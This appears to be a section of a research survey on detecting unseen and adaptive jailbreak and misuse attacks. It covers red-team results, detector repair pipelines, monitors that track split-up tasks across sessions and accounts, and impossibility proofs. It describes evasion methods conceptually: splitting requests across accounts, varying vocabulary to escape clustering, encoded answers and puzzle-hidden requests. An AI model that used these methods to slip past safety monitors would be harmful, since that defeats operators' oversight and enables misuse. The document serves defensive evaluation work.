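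Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, count an attack method as known if the defender has examples of it for setting thresholds, and as unseen otherwise. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a detector sold by the security company Sangfor and distinguish attacks that are new in form from those that are new in content. An attack that is new in form puts a familiar harmful request into an unfamiliar style, while one that is new in content asks in ordinary words for a kind of harm that the detector's training didn't cover.

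A new wording of a known attack is usually easier to catch than a new kind of attack. If the payments desk has already seen fifty false invoices, a detector trained on them has a fair chance of recognising the fifty-first, even with a different company name and amount. An adapted attack is one that someone has adjusted to get past a particular system, often by watching how the system responds. A fraudster who keeps changing an ordinary false invoice until the firm's detector passes it has adapted an attack without inventing a new kind. A zero-day may need no adaptation, because the detector was not trained to detect anything like it.

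### What a fixed test set measures

A miss rate on a fixed test set estimates how often a detector would miss attacks drawn from the same source as the test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) criticises the common practice of reusing old collections of jailbreaks and prompt injections, which worked against some earlier models when published. If a defender trained the detector on the same collections, or on similar ones, a low miss rate shows that it recognises familiar attacks but is not evidence about how well it detects kinds of attack it has not seen.

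A detector's miss rate in testing can understate the risk from attackers who adapt. Suppose the payments detector misses 10 of 1,000 test attacks, a rate of 1%. An attacker who finds one of those ten can reuse it, which brings the miss rate for that attacker close to 100%. The 1% is at best a rough guide to how many attempts a random search would take, and an attacker who learns from each refusal will need fewer.

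Raising a detector's average score may do little to stop a persistent attacker. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a detector that does 10% better on a fixed benchmark is typically not measurably harder for an adaptive attacker to evade. AIS's *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested the two models with automated attacks on 7,826 harmful requests. The models stopped nearly all the attacks that relied on fixed disguises, and most of the attacks that got through adjusted as they went.

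Tests with known attacks still help to identify weak systems. In July 2026 the research non-profit FAR.AI combined more than 60 published techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four models. It sought universal jailbreaks, defined as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost for those two above $14,200.

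FAR.AI calls its standard a floor, and the case of GPT-5.6 Sol supports that description. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak got that model to help with cyberattacks, although FAR.AI's search had found nothing.

### When the attacker can adapt

In adaptive evaluations, where the attacker may adjust to the defence, attacks have defeated nearly all the published defences tested. The newest of these evaluations, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), found an average attack success rate of about 92% against 21 defence configurations for web agents.

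That figure applies to an attacker who knows how the defence works and can test attacks against it several times. It isn't the miss rate for all attacks on a company, many of which may be crude. An operator can make such testing harder by limiting attempts and giving uninformative refusals, but shouldn't rely on the attacker not knowing how the defence works.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations against an automated attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one type that held used ordinary program code to check each answer before the user received it, and it allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

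The attackers were trying to extract secrets embedded in the system, so a defender could know in advance exactly what the system must not reveal. The list of approved suppliers gives the payments desk the same advantage, but no list could cover every sentence that might help someone make a biological weapon.

### How long experts need

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures safeguards by how much effort its own experts need to defeat them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found a 40-fold difference in effort between two models released six months apart. According to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes for the earlier model to several hours for the later one. AISI still found vulnerabilities in every system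 it tested.

The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reports that AISI's red team took about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. This appears to be the latest figure available. Protection varies widely, however. In *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's red-team lead says that the latest models from some providers take about 30 minutes to defeat, and those from others about five hours. The time can be about ten minutes for requests that developers have worked less hard to block.

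Six hours of expert work is an obstacle to a casual attacker. But if the expert finds a universal jailbreak, they can share it, and the next user may need only minutes. Automation may also reduce the expert time required. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### Whether a repair works on other attacks

*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that detectors trained on particular attacks can be very accurate on those attacks but are not guaranteed to recognise others. Similarly, a fix made after an attack may stop only the examples that prompted it.

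Anthropic tested this for Claude Code's auto mode. Apollo Research, a UK AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions during a two-week pilot. It shared a set of successful attacks with Anthropic, which hardened the gate, mainly by giving its classifier more information about the code and where it was going. Apollo then tested the gate on a separate set withheld from Anthropic. The gate caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

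Suppose the held-out set had 1,000 attacks and the gate had originally missed 120. The repair would have recovered 60 of those but lost about 18 of the 880 the gate had caught, leaving 78 misses. The loss matters more when the gate already misses few attacks. If it had originally missed only 3.8%, the same repair would have lost as many attacks as it recovered.

The retest is good evidence that the repair did more than block the examples Anthropic had received. It is weaker evidence about new kinds of attack, because the same company produced both sets of attacks in the same project. The comparison also used the same attacks before and after the repair, so it did not test the gate against an attacker who adapts to the new version. Anthropic says the 7% applies to deliberately difficult synthetic attacks and shouldn't be used as a miss rate for real traffic.

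Thresholds often don't carry over to new attacks or new honest traffic. The table compares the misses on hidden instructions in *Confidently Wrong*, described earlier, with two other results at the same thresholds. The researcher chose these thresholds on direct prompts.

| Detector | Jailbreaks missed | Diverting instructions in documents missed | Honest documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 13.6% | 69.3% | 39.7% |
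| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 1.0% | 69.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 8.3% | 96.7% | 2.7% |

The detectors did well on jailbreaks, which resemble what their developers built them to catch. When tested on documents, ProtectAI-v2 also flagged two fifths of the harmless ones, so changing its threshold would not fix both missed attacks and false alarms.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found a similar problem in detectors that read a model's internal activity. They set thresholds to flag 5% of a curated collection of harmless prompts. On prompts from real users, one detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model it protected. If the payments desk's false alarms rose by the same factor as in the worst case, from 100 a day to about 540, reviewing its alarms would take more than five hours instead of one.

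Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought false alarms closer to the target, but the detectors missed many attacks from some families, even where they were good overall at ranking attacks above harmless prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues also changed the example attacks that a detector uses for comparison, and found that improving coverage of one family could worsen coverage of another. An operator who adds examples of a new attack should therefore retest the detector on older attacks too.

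### Noticing that an attack is new

A defender can also try to detect novelty directly. Qian and colleagues built a monitor that looks at a series of attack prompts instead of judging each one alone. For each known attack method, it calculates how unusual the model's internal activity is for a new prompt compared with stored examples:

p = (1 + stored examples at least as unusual) / (1 + all stored examples)

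If the monitor has 99 examples of a method and the new prompt is more unusual than all of them, p is 1/100, which is evidence that the prompt came from another method. One version of the monitor averages this evidence, measured as −log p, over the latest ten prompts. It raises an alarm only if even the best-matching known method fits them poorly for three steps in a row, so a switch from one known attack to another should rarely cause an alarm.

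The researchers tested eleven attack methods on four open models, treating one method at a time as unseen. The ten-prompt version detected 46% of the switches to an unseen method, and a version that accumulates evidence over the whole series detected 65%. Neither raised an alarm in 1,835 series that used a single known method.

When a monitor raised an alarm, the system could escalate all later prompts in that series. In a replay of stored attacks, this raised the share of originally successful attacks that were stopped by 7 to 10 percentage points. With Prompt Guard 2 as the existing detector, for example, the share rose from 30.4% to between 37.4% and 40.0%. This gain depends on escalation always preventing the harm, which the experiments on human approval give good reason to doubt.

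Novel attacks were hardest to flag as new when they resembled a known one. The detection rate rose with the distance to the nearest known method, with a correlation of 0.98. All the prompts in these series were attacks, so the results can't show how often the monitor would mistake an honest user's new project for a new attack. The monitor would also have no series to examine if a fraudster sent each false invoice from a different account.

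### Finding what got through

A defender has to learn that a check failed before repairing it. A bounty pays outsiders to find attacks and report them privately. It can show that an attack exists, but not how common such attacks are in real traffic. A low count may only reflect who took part, as with the red-team counts for Constitutional Classifiers++.

Reports can also come from customers and independent researchers. Sangfor's security team collects new attacks from customer feedback, its own exercises, research papers and security forums. AISI shares its findings with developers, who try to fix the problems and report back. AI Frontiers argues that outside researchers need better ways to report jailbreaks.

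Whether anyone reports a missed attack depends on who notices the harm. If a fraudster diverts a real supplier's payment, the supplier will eventually ask for the money. With an invented invoice, no honest supplier is waiting to be paid, and somebody who got help with a weapon has no reason to report it.

Software can search for some new kinds of attack. Sangfor's system keeps conversations that are unusually distant from their ten nearest training examples. It groups similar conversations and sends any group of at least 30 to the security team. This can reveal a new kind of harm in ordinary-looking text, but 30 is far too many if one successful attack could be catastrophic. The system may also miss an attack that resembles familiar honest traffic.

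Random audit of traffic that passed doesn't depend on a complaint or an unusual appearance. If a share q of cases contains an attack, the chance that n randomly chosen cases contain none is (1 − q)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−nq). Setting this equal to 5% gives nq ≈ 3. When an audit finds no attacks, therefore,

95% upper bound on the attack rate ≈ 3 / n

After 300 audits that find no attack, the rate of missed attacks could still be as high as 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such audits, which is three days of the payments assistant's whole traffic and about 290 hours of work at 35 seconds a case. If the desk audited 1% of its unflagged payments each day, it would need about ten months.

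Even then, the desk would probably fail to show such a low rate. About one in 9,900 of its unflagged payments is an attack that the detector missed, so 30,000 audits would include about three attacks on average. If the auditors found one, the bound would rise to about 4.7 / n, and the desk would need about 47,000 audits to bring it below 1 in 10,000.

The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every attack they examine. If they recognise only half, the number of clean audits needed doubles to 60,000. For requests as rare as one in ten million, even perfect auditors would need to examine 30 million cases. A model could read that many, but it might miss the same attacks as the detector.

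Audits measure only past traffic, so ten clean months would not rule out a new attack tomorrow. An operator can get more from a small audit by including more cases where a missed attack would do serious harm. For example, 3,000 clean audits of large payments would show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them involved a missed attack, though this result would not apply to small payments.

### From first use to repair

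The period of exposure runs from an attacker's first success until the operator has a tested repair in place. Suppose ten false invoices of a new kind, each for $1,000, get past every check at the payments desk each day. If the desk audits a random 1% of passed payments and its auditors recognise every fraud, they will find the first one after about 100 fraudulent payments on average, which means ten days of exposure and $100,000 in losses.

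Ming and colleagues give the time that Sangfor's automated system then needs for a repair.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| People confirm the failure and prepare at least 30 examples | about 2 hours |
| Language models write about 4,000 training examples | about 5 hours |
| Automated checks remove bad examples and rebalance the rest | about 3 hours |
| The company retrains the detector | about 6 hours |
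| Further training, if the first result falls short | about 8 hours |

A repair takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 by the company's older manual process. Roughly half of the training examples are harmless, so the detector doesn't learn to block everything in an unfamiliar style or on a sensitive topic. The system keeps every example the current detector gets wrong or is unsure about, but only some of the easy ones.

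After the retest, the system releases a version only if its F1 score on the new threat is at least 95 out of 100 and no earlier threat's score has fallen by more than 5 points. A drop within that limit can still be serious, because a detector that had caught every example of an old attack without false alarms could start missing almost 10% of them and pass. In a high-stakes system, the operator should set separate limits for misses and false alarms.

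Between April and June 2026, the system repaired the detector for 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language for which the system's models wrote poor training examples, and people took over after two failed attempts. The final version of the detector scored between 96 and just over 99 on the six threats described in detail. The repaired detector also scored between 92 and 97 on attacks reproduced from published research, so it had learned more than the wording of Sangfor's own traffic. These are the company's own figures, and nobody tried to adapt an attack to each new version.

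On the payments desk, cutting the time to repair the detector from 90 hours to 16 would prevent about 31 fraudulent payments, worth $31,000. Doubling the share of payments the desk audits would take about an extra hour of work a day, but the desk would discover failures five days sooner and prevent about 50 fraudulent payments. A firm that already repairs its detector within a day may gain more from putting more effort into finding failures than from repairing them faster.

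The desk can act before the repair is ready. Once it has one example of the attack, it can search the logs for similar payments, ask the bank to recall recent ones and suspend the accounts involved. It can also hold every payment to a new supplier until someone has confirmed it by phone. If there are 60 such payments a day and each call takes five minutes, the calls add five hours of work a day, which is manageable for a day or two.

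An operator protecting dangerous knowledge can set a stricter threshold for the affected subject, or send those questions to a weaker model, until the retest is complete. A rule that blocks the exact text of the attack is quicker to add but easy to evade. Shutting off the whole model stops the attack but also cuts off every honest user. AI Frontiers reports that the US government shut down access to Fable 5 days after its launch because of an alleged narrow jailbreak for cyberattacks.

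In 2024, researchers proposed rapid response, which means retraining a detector on a few examples of a new attack. In later tests, *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) needed a median of two training updates (range 2 to 38) to reach its best performance on a new attack. It learned more slowly on more complex attacks, and its success rate often levelled off at a lower level. When Ming and colleagues tested it on Sangfor's threats, two kinds of misinformation looked so ordinary that AdaptiveGuard never detected them as new, so it never started to learn from them.

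*GuardrailAgent* (2026) automatically searches for newly published collections of jailbreaks and adds them to its stored examples, at an interval the operator chooses, such as weekly or monthly. The average delay before the system can use a new collection is three and a half days with a weekly search and about fifteen days with a monthly one. Attacks that their inventors keep secret won't appear in any collection.

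Full automation would also give attackers a way to interfere with the repair. If they could add harmless requests to the training data labelled as attacks, the new detector might block legitimate work. Partly for this reason, Sangfor keeps a person at the start of each repair. That person's work takes two hours, a small part of the total delay.

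## Attacks whose harm lies in meaning or context

Retraining a detector works when the new attacks share a feature that honest requests lack. Some attacks, such as semantic jailbreaks, share no such feature, because their harm lies in the meaning, purpose or context of a request, and an honest user could have written the same words.

Disguised wording is a different problem because the forbidden question is still in the text. A user might put it into code or scatter it through a long document, but a check that undoes the disguise can read it. Cunningham and colleagues note that a filter can decode many disguised answers without seeing the prompt, although some make sense only alongside it. Disguise also tends to make the model less useful, a loss that an attacker who can ask in plain words avoids. On a standard set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to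 49% under one such attack and to 32.3% under another.

A semantic attack can be hard to detect even when it is familiar. False invoices are an old fraud, and the payments desk may have thousands of examples. But if a false invoice for an ordinary amount matches a genuine one word for word, more examples won't help a detector that reads only the invoice.

### Three requests that look harmless

A chemistry teacher who wants to warn a class and a poisoner might both ask, in the same words, which household products are dangerous to mix. A detector would need information about who is asking and why to tell them apart. A person who reads only the question can't tell them apart either, but could phone the school to check.

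The second case is the auditor's email that Hossain and colleagues use as an example, in which the tool and the recipient are permitted but the agent has built the attachment from forbidden data. To catch this, a detector needs the user's original restriction and the file's history. A person needs the same facts in a readable form, and may still miss the connection, as some volunteers did in the approval study. Hossain and colleagues relate the problem to contextual integrity, the theory that privacy depends on whether a flow of information suits its context, not only on the data or the recipient.

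In the third case, someone splits a project into innocent questions and asks them from several accounts. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes people who used a model to help them get remote jobs under false identities. They asked it for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as honest applicants do. A detector would need to link the related requests and identify their combined purpose, while a person would need to see the requests together and have enough expertise to recognise the project.

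The teacher's question is an example of dual use, where the same knowledge has honest and harmful uses. Suppose 10,000 people ask it and one is a poisoner. A detector that reads only the question gives them all the same score, so the operator can refuse everyone or no one. If each wrongful refusal costs $10, refusing everyone costs about $100,000 to stop one poisoner. That isn't worthwhile if the same warning is printed on the bottle, but it could be for detailed help with a pathogen. Dual use is therefore hardest to handle when the answer is valuable to honest people and difficult to find elsewhere.

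### Reading the answer with the question

The Anthropic classifier described earlier, called an exchange classifier, reads each answer together with its prompt, so it can recognise an answer written in private code words if the prompt defines them.

In red-teaming, the exchange classifier let through 2 serious attacks in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older system of separate checks. If the two systems had been equally robust, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would still have occurred about one time in four. The time attackers needed also suggests that the exchange classifier is more robust. One attack on it drew out answers to all eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives, and its inventor reported 100 hours of work. Four attacks on the older system achieved this, after an average of 27 hours.

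The comparison changed the model as well as the context. A small model checked the answers in the older system, and a larger one, Claude Haiku 3.5, read them in the new one, which is why the new system needed about 50% more compute. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the larger model.

An exchange classifier can't tell the teacher from the poisoner, because both ask the same question and get the same answer. It also has too little information to judge the email, because the problem began several steps earlier.

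### Following a task from step to step

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested monitors on about 6,200 synthetic agent transcripts. In some, the user had split a harmful goal into three to thirteen innocent-looking requests. In others, a tool returned text containing a hostile instruction. Each harmful transcript has a harm window, which runs from the agent's first harmful commitment to the tool call that completes the goal. Pramod and colleagues counted detection as timely only if the monitor's first alarm came inside this window.

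The table shows how one model, Gemma 4, performed as the monitor when it could flag at most 10% of honest transcripts.

| What the monitor read and judged | Split-up tasks flagged | Flagged in the window | Injections flagged | Flagged in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message only | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| The whole history, judging what the tasks add up to | 96% | 17% | no usable threshold | no usable threshold |
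| The whole history, judging the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Extracts from the history, judging those | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

When the monitor judged the agent's action, adding the history raised detection of split-up tasks from 78% to 94%. When it instead judged what the tasks added up to, it did slightly better on split-up tasks but was close to guessing on injections. The honest transcripts in the injection test contained the same hostile instructions, which the agent had ignored, so a monitor that reacted to the instructions could not tell honest transcripts from attacks.

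Most of the badly timed alarms on split-up tasks came too early, often while the agent was doing preparatory work. An early alarm still stops a real attack, so an operator worried mainly about missed attacks may accept it. But when the agent refused at the first harmful step, the monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of transcripts, depending on the model, with a few exceptions. Those users would face an interruption or a review despite having received no harmful help.

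The 10% limit on false alarms is also generous. A service with 10,000 honest tasks a day could have 1,000 false alarms, which would take almost ten hours to review at 35 seconds each. The figures for timely alarms are optimistic because Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test data. Choosing them beforehand lowered Gemma's figures for split-up tasks by about 12 points on average. One model wrote all the agents' replies, and nobody adapted the attacks to the monitors.

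Reading the history takes more computation as the task grows. A monitor that reread the whole history after each of 70 messages would process 2,485 messages in total instead of 70, unless it could reuse its earlier work.

### Following an account over time

An attacker can also split an attack across separate conversations, so that no single history contains all of it. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) provides a benchmark of such attacks, with 109 hostile messages among about 1,100 sessions, about 1,000 of which contain no attack. A check on single messages would raise most of its false alarms in those attack-free sessions and still examine the attack only in fragments.

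*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) measured how much splitting a harmful request into pieces helps the attacker. It tested two harmful goals on nine models and counted an attack as successful if it obtained at least half the required components. Attacks succeeded in 18.7% of runs with everything in one prompt, 26% with the pieces spread over one conversation, and 37.4% with each piece in a new conversation. Splitting made little difference for two of the models.

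Their detector, Magnet, keeps a checklist for each account. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. After each session, a language model reads the assistant's output and marks every listed component with 1 if the user obtained it and 0 if not. The account's record combines all its sessions:

record = session 1 OR session 2 OR … OR session n

If one session gives 1000 and another gives 0010, the record becomes 1010. Magnet raises an alarm when the record covers a fixed share of the components for any attack. It ignores a user's stated purpose because anyone can claim to be a student.

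Judging each session separately caught 44.6% of attacks, while Magnet caught 75.0%. Another detector, which selected the 20 most suspicious messages from the whole account, caught 72.0%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 168 attacks and 168 harmless cases, in which Magnet would have caught five more attacks than that detector. Most of Magnet's improvement over judging sessions separately therefore came from using the account's history. Flooding reduced Magnet's detection rate less, though. When Isak and Dressman copied one session 25 times to bury the rest, Magnet's rate fell from 73% to 66%, and the other detector's fell from 59% to 43%.

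In a test where half the cases were attacks, about 95% of Magnet's alarms were real. Judging by the test figures, it flagged about 3.6% of harmless cases. At the same rates, only about 2% of its alarms would be real if one account in 1,000 were hostile.

If a record never expires, honest people also become more likely to look like attackers over time. Suppose an attack has five components, and an honest chemist has a 10% chance each year of obtaining any one of them in ordinary work. If the chances are independent, the chance of having all five is 1 in 100,000 after one year but about 12% after ten. Deleting old entries would prevent this, but a patient attacker could wait until they were deleted.

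Magnet can't detect an attack whose components nobody has listed, and an attacker can evade it by using several accounts. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through payment details, devices or network addresses, but they didn't test this.

### Following several accounts at once

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that links requests by their content, whichever account they come from. An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. The system then represents the request's meaning as a list of numbers and adds the request to the most similar group of earlier ones. If the request is suspicious enough, or its group has collected enough suspicious requests from other sessions, a second model reads the group's most suspicious requests together and decides whether to refuse the latest one.

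In a simulation of cyberattacks with 100 honest conversations for every hostile one, the system stopped at least one request in 65.8% of attacks, compared with 55% for an ordinary monitor. Both refused 1.47% of honest conversations, which would mean about 400 wrongful refusals among the simulation's 27,200 honest conversations. With ten honest conversations for every hostile one, the system caught between 81% and 87% of attacks, depending on its settings, and the ordinary monitor caught 75% at a similar false positive rate. Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows when the volume of honest traffic becomes very large. Even in the 100-to-1 simulation, attacks were ten times as common as at the payments desk.

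The added delay was negligible for about 99% of traffic, because only the rest waited for the second model. Comparing each request with groups of earlier transcripts, instead of with every transcript, keeps the search short. If a million transcripts fell into 10,000 groups, each request would need 10,000 comparisons instead of a million. The system must store a summary and suspicious excerpts for each group, so storage grows with the number of groups.

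Six red-teamers with full knowledge of the system attacked successive versions for two months. They found that using different vocabulary for related tasks could spread an attack across several groups and delay its review. Brown and colleagues responded by comparing each request with several nearby groups, but say that a determined attacker can still hide some of the evidence. The system caught ordinary jailbreaks more often as related attempts accumulated, because attackers reused variations of the same attack from new accounts.

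All these methods reduce users' privacy. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as a surveillance mechanism over users. Magnet's records could be tiny, since a list of 200 components fits in 25 bytes, but a record that somebody has obtained four of the five parts of a weapon is sensitive even if it is wrong. Brown and colleagues' system has a model read excerpts from different customers together, which a hospital or law firm might not accept. Linking accounts by network address could treat everyone at a university as one suspect.

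### What the impossibility proofs establish

Several theorems show that, under certain assumptions, no filter can stop every harmful exchange. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) give three arguments against relying on filters. They distinguish semantic censorship, which blocks text for its meaning, from syntactic censorship, which looks for set patterns.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no general procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. No filter can therefore correctly sort every program into safe and unsafe. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory, but judging what a program does is also difficult in practice. A filter can still be right about most programs and refuse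 those it can't classify, though this causes more false alarms.

Another argument, about encoded answers, has three premises:

1. The model can apply any reversible code that a user describes.
2. The filter reads the answer without knowing which codes the user can decode.
3. The filter must block any answer that the user could turn back into something forbidden.

A harmless-looking answer might then encode a forbidden one, so the filter has to block everything or nothing. The proof needs all three premises. Models make mistakes with complicated codes, and an operator who accepts a few misses can reject the third premise and block only answers that are likely to be encoded. Glukhov and colleagues also say the strict result doesn't cover filters that check the prompt and answer together, as an exchange classifier does.

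Their remaining argument is that permitted pieces can form a forbidden whole. In the extreme case, a system that allows only two different answers could still leak any text one bit at a time, assuming that the model follows the attacker's instructions exactly and no filter catches them. In less extreme cases, the attacker must know which pieces to request and how to assemble them, which may be the knowledge the attacker lacks.

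The extreme case also shows how a filter can make an attack harder without making it impossible. At eight bits per character, a 1,000-character answer would take 8,000 queries. If each query had an independent 0.1% chance of being detected, and detection led to a permanent ban, the attacker would have about a 0.03% chance of finishing (0.999⁸⁰⁰⁰).

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, base their proofs on cryptography. Their main theorem uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. A standard puzzle asks for

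r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two secret prime numbers and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Someone who doesn't know the primes must square r, take the remainder, and repeat this t times. With r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77, that takes ten squarings and gives 16. The puzzle's maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11, so can replace the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. That remainder is 4, and 2⁴ is 16. Real puzzles use primes so large that nobody knows a practical way to find them from n.

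Some puzzles may be solvable in the time a model has, but not in the time available to a much faster prompt filter. Ball and colleagues prove that, if such puzzles exist, there is a model for which an attacker can hide harmful requests inside prompts that look innocent. The model solves the puzzle and recovers the request, while the filter can't tell these prompts from ordinary ones. If the model and the attacker cooperate through cryptographic keys, the result extends to slower filters, provided they still run in a reasonable time.

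Ball and colleagues prove that any model has a counterpart whose harmful answers no efficient output filter can distinguish from the original model's answers, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The proof requires a standard of harm that is hard to apply, and they point out that output filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognise.

These theorems establish that some models can't be filtered, not that every filter fails on every model. The model in the main proof is built to solve puzzles and obey the instructions it finds. Ball and colleagues accept that this behaviour may be contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until someone exploited them. They also conclude that filters without access to a model's internals can't make it safe. These results are a good reason not to promise perfect filtering, but they don't provide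 a miss rate for a particular filter on a particular model.

The theorems also don't rule out detection by checks that use the model's internals. A probe on the model's activations uses what the model has already computed, so it may not need to solve the puzzle again. Nobody has proved, however, that a probe would detect the hidden request.

### Facts that a slower check cannot recover

The teacher and the poisoner pose a problem that has nothing to do with computing time. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a request is hostile once a detector has read it:

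odds after reading = odds before reading × P(text | hostile) / P(text | honest)

If hostile and honest users are equally likely to write a text, reading it doesn't help tell them apart, whether a small model checks it in 50 milliseconds or a larger one reasons about it for a minute. Slower checking helps when the text contains evidence that is hard to interpret, as in a long program or a disguised request.

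An identity check adds evidence that the text doesn't contain. Suppose 90% of the honest people who ask the chemistry question can prove that they teach or work in chemistry, but a poisoner has only a 1% chance of doing so. Among those who pass, about one in 900,000 is hostile, down from one in 10,000 among everyone who asks. If the operator answers only those who pass, it stops 99% of poisoners and wrongly refuses about 1,000 honest people for each poisoner who asks, instead of the 9,999 it would refuse by answering no one. The cost per poisoner stopped falls from about $100,000 to about $10,000. The saving would be much smaller if most of the honest people asking were students without credentials.

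Restricted access works in the same way, but some dangerous people have good credentials. Glukhov and colleagues recommend access control because it lets an operator limit what untrusted users and data sources can reach without judging the meaning of every message.

In the email case, the agent's own history contains the missing facts, and a monitor that records where files came from can supply them automatically. If the record has gaps, a person can ask the user whether the auditor was meant to receive the raw data, whereas a second model with the same incomplete record could only guess.

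Identity checks can also help when an attacker splits a project across accounts, by making extra accounts harder to get, though they don't reveal what the pieces are for. If every account belongs to a verified organisation, an attacker who wants twenty accounts in different names has to deceive the verifier twenty times or take over existing ones.
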